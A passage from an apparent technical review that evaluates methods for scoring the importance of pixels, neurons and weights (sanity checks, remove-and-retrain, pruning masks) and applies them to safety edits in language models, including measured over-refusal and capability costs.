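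| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input; integrated gradients | Gradient, or average gradient, times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outlines remained |

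Guided backpropagation did worst in the weight test, where its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The method's map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from its map for a network with entirely random weights.

### Why an edge map looks like an explanation

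The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained model. Such a map would show the outline of a bird even if the classifier had learned nothing, or had learned to recognise birds by the sky behind them. The map can still be convincing because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can appear in a gradient map without learning, using a network with one layer. The network slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is on. Inside a uniform area, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes. This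 happens even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues think something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients can also reproduce the image by multiplying the gradients by it. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero, and a digit on a black background stays visible even when the gradients are random.

### Disputes over how to compare the maps

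An early version of the study made integrated gradients look worse than the final version did. It reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 on MNIST between maps from trained and randomized networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tracing this figure to two choices. The study had included black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in any network, and the hundreds of ties push the correlation up. The study had also dropped the signs of the scores. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random, which is the correlation between two maps made by multiplying one image by unrelated sets of random numbers. With the signs kept, it fell to zero.

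The final paper reports the correlation with and without the signs, and confirms that the signs change almost at once. How much this matters to someone who still sees the same digit in the picture is disputed. Someone choosing which weights to delete needs the signs, but SNIP's scores omit them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may respond to the digit too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. The same may be true of ImageNet, where the labelled object often sits alone in the middle. They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one would not:

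- In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes.

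Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. In the last task, for example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, but a random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient also passed, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but one example is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on learned weights. The examples don't show that an ordinary map of a single object contains much information about the model.

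The similarity measure can also favour bad maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that structural similarity is lowest, and the test result therefore best, when the two maps are uncorrelated. A method that draws fresh random noise for every map would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient did so well.

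Binder and colleagues also object to randomizing from the top. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, its upper layers cannot either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases, so the two maps should be partly alike. Strong signals from the trained lower layers also tend to stay strong as they pass through the random upper layers. Suppose one group of signals is at least five times as strong as another group of the same number, and both pass through random weights. When the stronger group adds a positive amount to a neuron's input, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 6 per cent chance of adding more.

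Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, the network's output scores for 1,000 classes stayed closely correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little. These arguments are strongest when much of the network is still trained, so they are a weaker defense of the guided backpropagation maps that looked the same after every weight was randomized.

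### Repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight test. One of their versions reduces noise by averaging the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

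The other version randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy, or disorder, of the scores increases, rather than comparing the two maps directly. It ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original result, and sometimes ranked maps of pure noise above real methods. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the original test and both repairs on a scale from 0 to 1, and every rating fell between 0.52 and 0.74.

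The scores from every method Binder and colleagues tried changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so every method passes if any change is enough. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation failed the test because its scores changed too little. There is no agreed threshold for how much change a method needs to pass, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

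### What passing and failing imply

If the comparison is fair, a score that stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones cannot depend on what the model learned. A fair comparison excludes entries that are zero in any network, keeps the signs where they matter, and uses a task on which trained and random networks ought to differ. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also recommends using several random networks, in case one gives similar scores by chance.

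Passing a randomization test shows much less than failing one. The review points out that a changed map does not guarantee that the original was correct. For example, if someone used a model's weights to seed a random number generator and treated its output as importance scores, any change in the weights would completely change the scores, but they would still be meaningless. Testing whether a score is faithful requires separate experiments that remove the high-scoring parts. In one such test by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient, although it had done worse in the randomization test.

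### Language models and internal components

Results for images may not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran both tests on BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They used integrated gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. On images, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity between the original and randomized maps. On text, the typical similarity was close to zero either way. They attribute this better result partly to how the scores for text are added up. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and when the scores for these numbers are added to give one score per word, positive and negative values cancel. The averages are based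 on only ten examples.

The weight test remains in use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), another review, lists it among the measures of whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea from saliency maps to internal parts of a model, including circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The proposal is to apply the same method to many randomized models, measure how well each explanation fits its own model, and calculate

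p = (1 + number of random models with a fit at least as good) / (1 + number of random models)

If none of 99 random models matches the trained model's fit, p is 0.01. For importance scores, the suggested measure of fit is the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change in any network, trained or not, so gradient scores may fit random models as well as the trained one. A high p would then show that the good fit doesn't depend on what the model learned, but not that the scores are wrong.

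### What to randomize when the scores are for weights

The weight test does not work well for scores assigned to weights. Ranking weights by size would pass it easily, because random new weights fall in a different order of size. SNIP's score, weight times gradient, would change for the same reason even if its gradients contained no useful information. Replacing the weights therefore makes the scores look too different, whereas in the image tests the gradient was multiplied by the picture, which stayed fixed and made the maps look too similar.

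Training a second network on shuffled labels also makes the masks harder to compare, because neuron 12 in one training run may not have the same function as neuron 12 in another. The two masks could differ even if both were right.

A better test is to keep the model unchanged and randomize the examples used for scoring. For instance, one could randomly choose which prompt in each of Eswar and colleagues' 64 pairs counts as harmful, then recompute the mask and repeat the edit. If the new mask were nearly the same, or installed refusal just as well, the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts would have contributed little to the choice of neurons.

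The overlap between the two masks should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on mask size. It is about 0.33 for two random masks that each cover half of a network, as SalUn's do, and about 0.005 for two that each cover 1 per cent. Two masks computed from different samples of real examples provide an upper reference point, the overlap to expect when nothing is wrong.

Instead of using a randomized network, researchers can also compare a language model with the same model before safety training. Because one was trained from the other, their neurons correspond much better than those of two separately trained networks. If a supposed refusal mask looked the same in both, it would probably reflect something that predates safety training. The mask could still be useful, because safety training may build on an existing ability to recognise harmful requests.

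### Tests on pruning masks

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested SNIP and two other pruning methods by computing each mask on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then training the pruned network on the real images. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with masks from real data. They also moved the surviving connections to random places within each layer, again without loss of accuracy. They concluded that only the share of weights kept in each layer mattered. To check this, they set the shares by a simple rule that uses no data and picked the weights to keep within each layer at random.

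| Network and image set | Weights removed | Accuracy with SNIP (%) | Accuracy with random mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.65 | 93.77 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 71.81 | 71.37 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 64.81 | 66.82 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 98% | 47.97 | 60.11 |

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, independently reached the same conclusion. Neither shuffling SNIP's mask within each layer nor drawing new starting weights for the remaining connections reduced accuracy. Keeping the lowest-scoring weights instead of the highest did reduce it, so the scores carried some information. But reversing the ranking also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so this result is consistent with the view that SNIP's scores help decide how many weights to keep in each layer, but not which ones. GraSP, a related method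 that uses curvature, did equally well with its ranking reversed. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer the partial explanation that shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights hardly changes the distribution of the surviving weights.

Both teams applied SNIP and GraSP before training, when the networks had not learned anything the scores could reflect. The remaining method in Su and colleagues' study trained the network first, but it ranked the weights by size and then reset the surviving ones to their starting values. Safety edits start from trained models, where the evidence is more favourable. Frankle and colleagues also applied SNIP after some training. When they pruned later, the pruned networks were more accurate, and shuffling the mask did more damage because the scores had begun to pick out particular weights.

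More recent results vary with the method and the network. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), masks learned by optimization clearly beat shuffled and reversed versions. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), masks shuffled within layers did about as well as the originals on two convolutional image classifiers, although the originals came from repeated rounds of training and pruning.

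These pruning experiments measured success by accuracy after further training, which can make up for a poor choice of weights. The results therefore apply most directly to edits that retrain the selected weights, and less to edits that only delete weights. The experiments also used image classifiers pruned to save computation, so they cannot show whether a mask for refusal or dangerous knowledge depends on the examples used to compute it. This is worth checking because unlearning masks computed for different classes can be nearly the same. The check requires scoring the weights again on scrambled examples and repeating the edit, but not training a new model.

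## Removal tests: whether high-scoring parts cause the behaviour

A score can depend on what a model has learned and still rank the wrong parts highest. The direct test is to remove the highest-ranked parts and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers first ran such tests on image pixels, and some of the difficulties they met also affect tests on neurons and weights.

### Removing from both ends of the ranking

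In a removal test, the tester removes parts of the model from lowest-ranked to highest-ranked and tracks how long the behaviour survives, then restores the model and repeats the test in the reverse order. If the ranking is faithful, the first run should do little damage until few parts remain, and the second should do a lot of damage immediately. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes both orders for image heatmaps and proposes the area between the two damage curves as a measure of heatmap quality.

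A removal test needs to delete both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring parts, because almost any large removal hurts a network. If deleting the top 30 per cent of neurons ruins a model, that is evidence for the ranking only if deleting the bottom 30 per cent does not. Testing both ends also matters because a ranking can be accurate at only one of them, and pruning relies on the bottom of the list while deleting a dangerous ability relies on the top.

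### Damage from the removal itself

If a network trained on whole photographs becomes less accurate when some pixels are replaced with grey, the missing pixels may have been important, or the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that these causes are hard to tell apart.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the first classifier could not use it.

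Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds on this:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace the top 10 per cent with the average colour, and make further versions with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, five times over, and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels and for an edge detector. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than either.

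Hooker and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones at the top. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the useful features.

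On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random choice at every level of removal. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, a popular way to clean up a map, did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random choice. Squaring without averaging raised the three basic methods only slightly above random. The basic methods may have done badly partly because ranking pixels by signed score puts strongly negative ones last, although they matter too.

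### What retraining measures

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the importance scores, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Its main result therefore doesn't show that gradients describe the original network no better than chance. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak and the map correctly highlights the beak. A new network trained on images with the beaks removed can learn to use the wings, and the map is then rated poorly even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal partly because they expected such duplication to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information was removed.

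Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring importance maps before running ROAR improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image sets, even though blurring uses no information about the network and so cannot make a map more informative about it. Blurring also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to remove some of its biases.

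The reason seems to be the shape of the holes. On photographs of birds, removing half of each picture as scattered random pixels left the retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while removing half as one random rectangle left 28 per cent. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot infer a missing head, so ROAR favours any map whose high scores form solid blobs. The methods that did well in ROAR may have benefited from this, because Hooker and colleagues observed that they tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the outline of the removed area revealed information about the picture. Such a leak could explain why a method does worse than random if its holes trace the object.

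Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example in which the input is two coin flips and the correct label is the first flip. One map points to whichever flip the model uses, which is the first in half the cases and the second in the other half. Another map always points to the first flip, whatever the model does. The second map contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because it always removes the answer. ROAR measures how much information about the label a map removes from the data, and the model may use different information.

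The objection that removal creates an unfamiliar state is somewhat weaker for edits to weights. An image with 90 per cent of its pixels missing is used only for testing, but people use edited models with the weights missing, so the damage matters whatever its cause. The objection still applies when removal is used to explain behaviour. If zeroing some neurons stops a model from giving a certain kind of answer, those neurons may have produced the answer, or their absence may have disrupted a later part of the network. Retraining after the removal shows whether the rest of the network can take over, but as the experiments with shuffled pruning masks showed, it can also make a poor choice of weights look good.

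### Neurons that wake up

Removing some parts of a network can activate others. In a ReLU network, many neurons output zero for any given image and so add nothing to the answer. Suppose a neuron receives a signal of 1 from one neighbour and −2 from another. The sum is −1, so the ReLU returns zero. Deleting the second neighbour makes the neuron output 1.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can mislead researchers who prune a network to find out how it works. Such researchers often look for the smallest set of neurons that still reproduces the network's response to an image, and call it the critical pathway. Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning method that deliberately exploited the weakness. It scored each neuron by its output times its gradient and repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring neurons,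 but spared any that were silent at the time. When they ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs until a tenth of the neurons remained, about 69 per cent of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network.

This method was designed to fail, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary practice. It does prove that a set of neurons can reproduce a response it did not originally produce. Distillation-guided routing, an existing method that learns an adjustable gate for each neuron, showed the same effect on a smaller scale. When every gate started fully open, about 8 per cent of the neurons it selected had been silent. When the gates started at random values, its selection matched the active neurons less closely.

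Their remedy is to score neurons in the intact network, using either output times gradient or integrated gradients, and keep the top scorers. Silent neurons then score zero. They supported this partly with ROAR, where smoothing their maps improved the results further, as expected from Song and colleagues' findings. The remedy suits explaining what a network did, but it is riskier for deleting dangerous knowledge because it misses backup neurons that are silent now but become active when others are removed.

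### Seven rankings on five language models

Eswar and colleagues brought the two-ended test to language models. They removed neurons by zeroing whole rows of weights, with no retraining afterwards. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, and ranked all the rows of a model in one list, apart from those tied to individual words. They compared seven rankings:

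- random numbers
- the average size of the row's weights
- Wanda's score, added up over the row
- mean activation, the average size of the row's output on sample text
- layer-wise relevance propagation, in a version adapted to transformers
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero
- a consensus, which averages a row's positions in the relevance propagation and integrated gradients lists.

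Many safety edits use plain gradient size, weight times gradient or the diagonal Fisher score. The study tests closely related scores instead, so its results apply to these three only by analogy.

The measure of damage is perplexity, which expresses how unsure a model is about the next word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 10 means that it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B scores 10.6 on the test text. A model that guessed evenly among all the entries in Llama 3's vocabulary would score about 128,000, so anything near or above that figure means the model has stopped working. Eswar and colleagues also measured average accuracy on eight standard tasks, where a broken model gets about 30 per cent by guessing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of its rows removed:

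| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest-ranked rows removed | Perplexity, highest-ranked rows removed | Task accuracy, lowest-ranked rows removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6 |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2 |
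| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3 |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2 |

Integrated gradients and the consensus clearly identified rows that the model needed less, although it still lost most of its ability when so many were removed. The advantage is clearer with smaller removals. When 10 per cent of rows were removed, choosing them by integrated gradients left perplexity at 18 and accuracy at 58 per cent, compared with about 40,000 and 31 per cent for random rows.

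The result for relevance propagation is weaker than its perplexity suggests. That perplexity, 830, is nearly a thousand times lower than the random baseline's, but task accuracy is no better. Both models are broken, although the one with lower perplexity predicts the next word less badly.

On all five models, the last three rankings in the table did far less damage than the others at 30 per cent. The order was different when less was removed from Gemma. Removing the 10 per cent of rows that Wanda or mean activation ranked lowest left Gemma's perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the 10 per cent that integrated gradients ranked lowest raised it to 57. Gemma also handles images, so the rows that Wanda and mean activation ranked lowest may have had no part in processing text. Removing 15 per cent by Wanda's ranking raised perplexity to about 15,000.

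### The gap between the two ends

To sum up each ranking in one number, Eswar and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other:

gap = perplexity with the highest-ranked rows removed − perplexity with the lowest-ranked rows removed

They argue that this also answers the objection about unfamiliar states, because both removals disrupt the model equally and the disruption cancels in the subtraction. If so, a random ranking should have a gap near zero, but its gap was about −117,000 on Llama-3.1-8B and −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B. Once a model has collapsed, small differences in the mask cause large changes in its perplexity, and those changes do not cancel.

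The gap also gives too little weight to the lower perplexity. It is 791,000 for mean activation and 1.4 million for integrated gradients, so mean activation looks more than half as good. Dividing the perplexities is fairer because it amounts to comparing average losses. With integrated gradients, perplexity was about 14,000 times as high after removing the highest-ranked rows as after removing the lowest-ranked ones. With mean activation, it was only about seven times as high.

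For the same reason, the claim that Wanda ranks the rows of Qwen3-8B backwards should be treated with caution. Its gap there is −9.8 million, but a random list gives −5.1 million. Wanda was also designed to score single weights, so a poor result from adding up its scores over whole rows and comparing rows across layers doesn't count against its original use.

### A steady ranking can be wrong

The results show that a ranking isn't necessarily reliable just because it stays the same when computed on a different amount of text. This check is easy to run. Eswar and colleagues did so by computing each ranking on 8 passages and again on 128, then measuring the rank correlation between the two.

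| Ranking, Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation | Overlap of the two 30% masks | Perplexity, lowest-ranked 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The two steadiest rankings were useless for choosing rows to remove, and the pattern was the same on Qwen3-8B. Wanda's score consists largely of the weights themselves, so it is steady for much the same reason as a ranking by weight size. But integrated gradients was steadier than relevance propagation and also did less damage, so unsteadiness should not be taken as a good sign.

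### The right layers or the right rows

To find out whether the rankings had identified the right rows or only the right layers, Eswar and colleagues compared them with random masks matched by layer. The figures are perplexities after removing 30 per cent of the rows:

| | The method's own rows | Random rows, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relevance propagation | 830 | 459 |
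| Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |
| Qwen3-8B, relevance propagation | 724 | 649 |
| Qwen3-8B, integrated gradients | 229 | 3,239 |

For relevance propagation, random rows did less damage than the method's own picks on both models. Nearly all of its advantage over a fully random list came from which layers it left alone. The shuffling experiments found the same for SNIP. The headline result, in which attribution methods beat random choice by orders of magnitude, therefore does not show that relevance propagation can distinguish between rows. Integrated gradients passes the same check easily. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls only with the consensus, at 66, and conclude that layer counts alone do not explain its success. This is true of the consensus, but they omit the less favourable comparison with relevance propagation.

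They also tested masks based on where the two methods agree and disagree. Removing only the rows that both methods placed in their bottom 30 per cent left Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity almost unchanged at 10.7. Removing the rows that only relevance propagation placed there gave 28, still better than the consensus mask's 66, and they suggest that the rows on which the methods disagree carry the stronger signal. But both masks are smaller than the consensus mask. The two lists share about two thirds of their rows, so on the definitions given, the first mask covers about 20 per cent of all rows and the second about 10 per cent. When the consensus mask removes only 10 per cent, perplexity is 16, better than the second mask's 28. The first mask's 10.7 is harder to explain by size alone, since the consensus mask gives 30 when it removes 20 per cent.

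### Adding refusal

Finding rows that a model can do without is easier than finding rows tied to one behaviour. Eswar and colleagues tested the harder task with their edit that adds refusal, which chooses rows by comparing matched harmful and harmless prompts. They applied it to four instruction-following models in five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. They then tested the edited models on 500 new harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones.

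After edits to rows chosen by relevance propagation, integrated gradients or the consensus, Llama-3.1-8B refused 82% to 95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate prompts. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Editing rows chosen by mean activation did not increase refusal in any area.

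These figures are somewhat optimistic. For each method and area, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of mask size and protection for general language ability, then reported the one with the highest refusal rate among those that met limits on perplexity and on refusing harmless prompts. Neighbouring settings came within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best.

The comparison with matched random masks is stronger evidence because the differences are much larger than that. For relevance propagation on Llama-3.1-8B, they drew three random masks per area, again matched by layer.

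| Area | Rows zeroed | Refusal rate, chosen rows | Refusal rate, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Medical advice | 10% | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Legal advice | 10% | 0.56 | 0.005 |

The method could not tell spare rows from others within a layer, but it did pick out rows that matter for refusal. These results are compatible because they used different scores. The first score measures importance for predicting ordinary text, while the second measures the difference between two kinds of prompt, which removes much of what the prompts have in common.

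On hate, the edit raised the refusal rate by about 0.33 over the unedited model, compared with 0.54 over the random masks. The last two results in the table are weaker evidence. Zeroing 10 per cent of the rows damaged the model so badly, even when the method chose them, that its score on arithmetic problems fell to zero. Random masks of that size may well have left the model unable to write a recognisable refusal. Eswar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the number of rows and not to the method, but integrated gradients reached refusal rates of 0.58 and 0.54 in these areas with only 1 per cent of the rows.

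Integrated gradients added more refusal than relevance propagation in nine of ten cases on the two smaller Llama models, while the two methods were about even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The general removal test instead favoured relevance propagation on the base versions of the smaller Llamas, where the rows it ranked lowest were safer to remove. A developer therefore can't choose a score for a safety edit by checking which one prunes best, and has to test it on the behaviour and model in question.

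### What the refusal cost

The matched harmless prompts were an easy test of over-refusal. Eswar and colleagues also used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30 per cent of them. After the edits, it refused between 57 and 88 per cent, depending on the method and the area. The edited models were therefore much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than the figures for harmful prompts suggest.

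The edits also made the model worse at arithmetic. The unedited model solved 51 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The edits for hate and crime lowered this by 22 to 34 percentage points, or about two fifths to two thirds of the original score. Most of the random edits lowered it even more, which suggests that the protection for general language ability helped to some extent. But perplexity had barely changed, so anyone relying on it alone would have missed the loss.

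The chosen rows are therefore specific in Eswar and colleagues' narrow sense, since they beat the random masks, but not in the wider one. Beating the random masks shows that the ranking contains information about refusal, but Eswar and colleagues mark the edited models as unsuitable for deployment.

### One set that works and the only set that works

A set of rows is sufficient if zeroing it produces the effect, and necessary if no edit can produce the effect without changing it. The refusal experiment tests sufficiency directly, because the researchers zeroed the rows, changed nothing else and saw refusal rise. It does not test necessity, but the results count against it. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both added refusal, although their top 1 per cent of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent. If one edit works while leaving most of the other's rows in place, most of those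 rows cannot be necessary.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on many interchangeable sets of rows, but the rows shared by the two methods' lists might account for most of the effect. Random lists of that size would overlap by about 0.5 per cent, and these overlap roughly ten times as much. One per cent of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B is nearly 14,000, so at an overlap of 5.9 per cent, the figure for hate, the two lists share about 1,500 rows. Zeroing only the shared rows, then zeroing each list without them, would show whether refusal depends mainly on them, but the study did not include this experiment.

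It is harder to show that the chosen rows are necessary, because a tester would have to leave them intact and search the rest of the network for another set with the same effect. Failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

### When the mask and the judge look for the same words

The edit and its evaluation both depend on how refusals are worded. The scores are based on the opening words of typical refusing and complying replies, and the judge, a small language model trained to separate refusals from other replies, also responds to typical phrases. An edit that only taught the model to open its replies in a refusing tone might satisfy both measures, even if the replies went on to give useful instructions. Random controls do not rule this out, because the random rows were not chosen for their effect on those opening words.

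Eswar and colleagues recognise the problem. They mainly answer that the refusals carried over to SorryBench, a separate set of 450 harmful questions in 45 categories, where the edits for hate and crime reached refusal rates between 0.76 and 0.98. This answer is weaker than it appears. The same judge scored these replies, so the test shows that refusing language spread to new questions, but not that the replies withheld anything. Random edits also reached refusal rates of 0.78 on hate and 0.84 on crime, compared with 0.80 and 0.76 for integrated gradients. Relevance propagation reached 0.86 on crime, barely more than random edits.

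They suggest a judge that recognises refusals in many wordings. It would be more direct to check whether the reply contains the harmful information the prompt requested, regardless of wording.

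## Stability: whether scores agree across data, seeds and methods

A removal test evaluates one mask, made from one set of examples on one model. If another set of harmful prompts gave a very different mask, a developer would not know which of the two to delete or freeze. Such disagreement would show that a mask partly reflects the choice of examples. Agreement would not prove a mask right, since the most stable rankings in Eswar and colleagues' removal tests were useless for choosing rows. Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters for safety edits by repeating published searches for safety regions on ten datasets.

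### Ten datasets and four search methods

The searches rank different parts of the model:

- SNIP and Wanda, which Li and colleagues count as one method because the same earlier study applied both to safety, score single weights. The examples are harmful questions with short refusals as answers, and the region is the top few per cent of each grid of weights.
- SafeNeuron scores a neuron by how much the model's internal signals change without it, and keeps the neurons that score highly on every harmful question.
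- NLSR trains small add-on matrices, known as LoRA weights, to make the model safer, then simplifies them and keeps the largest entries.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of neighbouring layers in the middle of the model.

Of the four methods, only SNIP ranks by gradients. For each method, Li and colleagues took the first of ten datasets from the method's original paper and drew the other nine from a public collection of harmful questions. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The researchers also computed a region for ordinary instructions in the same way and removed its members from each safety region.

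| Method | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap without weights that ordinary tasks need |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several mask sizes. Wanda's score depends heavily on the weight's own size, which is the same for every dataset, so its higher overlap doesn't show that it is better at finding safety weights. NLSR's 0.01, on a Mistral model, may exaggerate the disagreement. Two LoRA matrices act on the model through their product, and many different pairs have the same product, so their entries can differ even when their effect is the same.

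Li and colleagues could not reproduce SafeLayer's results. Its first stage, which finds the layers where the model's internal signals for harmful and harmless questions start to diverge, gave much the same answer on all ten datasets. The second stage rescales a run of layers, counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model then refuses, and extends the run one layer at a time until the count peaks. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge, but neither gave the published count for Llama 2. The judge could explain that mismatch, but not why the peaks fell at different layers for three sets of questions that the same judge scored. For Llama 2, the peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

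### Overlap by chance

Whether 0.29 is low depends on what one compares it with. If two random masks each cover a share p of the weights, they have p² of the weights in common and cover 2p − p² between them, so

expected overlap of two random masks ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Two random masks of 1 per cent would share, on average, about 0.5 per cent of their combined entries (0.01 / 1.99). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for small sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words. It calculates how often two random sets would overlap as much as the observed ones.

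For ten random masks, the formula becomes

expected overlap of ten random masks ≈ p¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

With p = 0.01, the overlap expected by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹. In a model with seven billion weights, the chance that ten random masks share even one weight is less than one in ten billion. The ten SNIP regions of 1 per cent on Llama-2-7B had an overlap of 0.29, so they clearly share a real signal. That signal need not be about safety, because SNIP multiplies each gradient by the weight, and large weights therefore tend to score highly on any text.

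### Why ten regions overlap less than two

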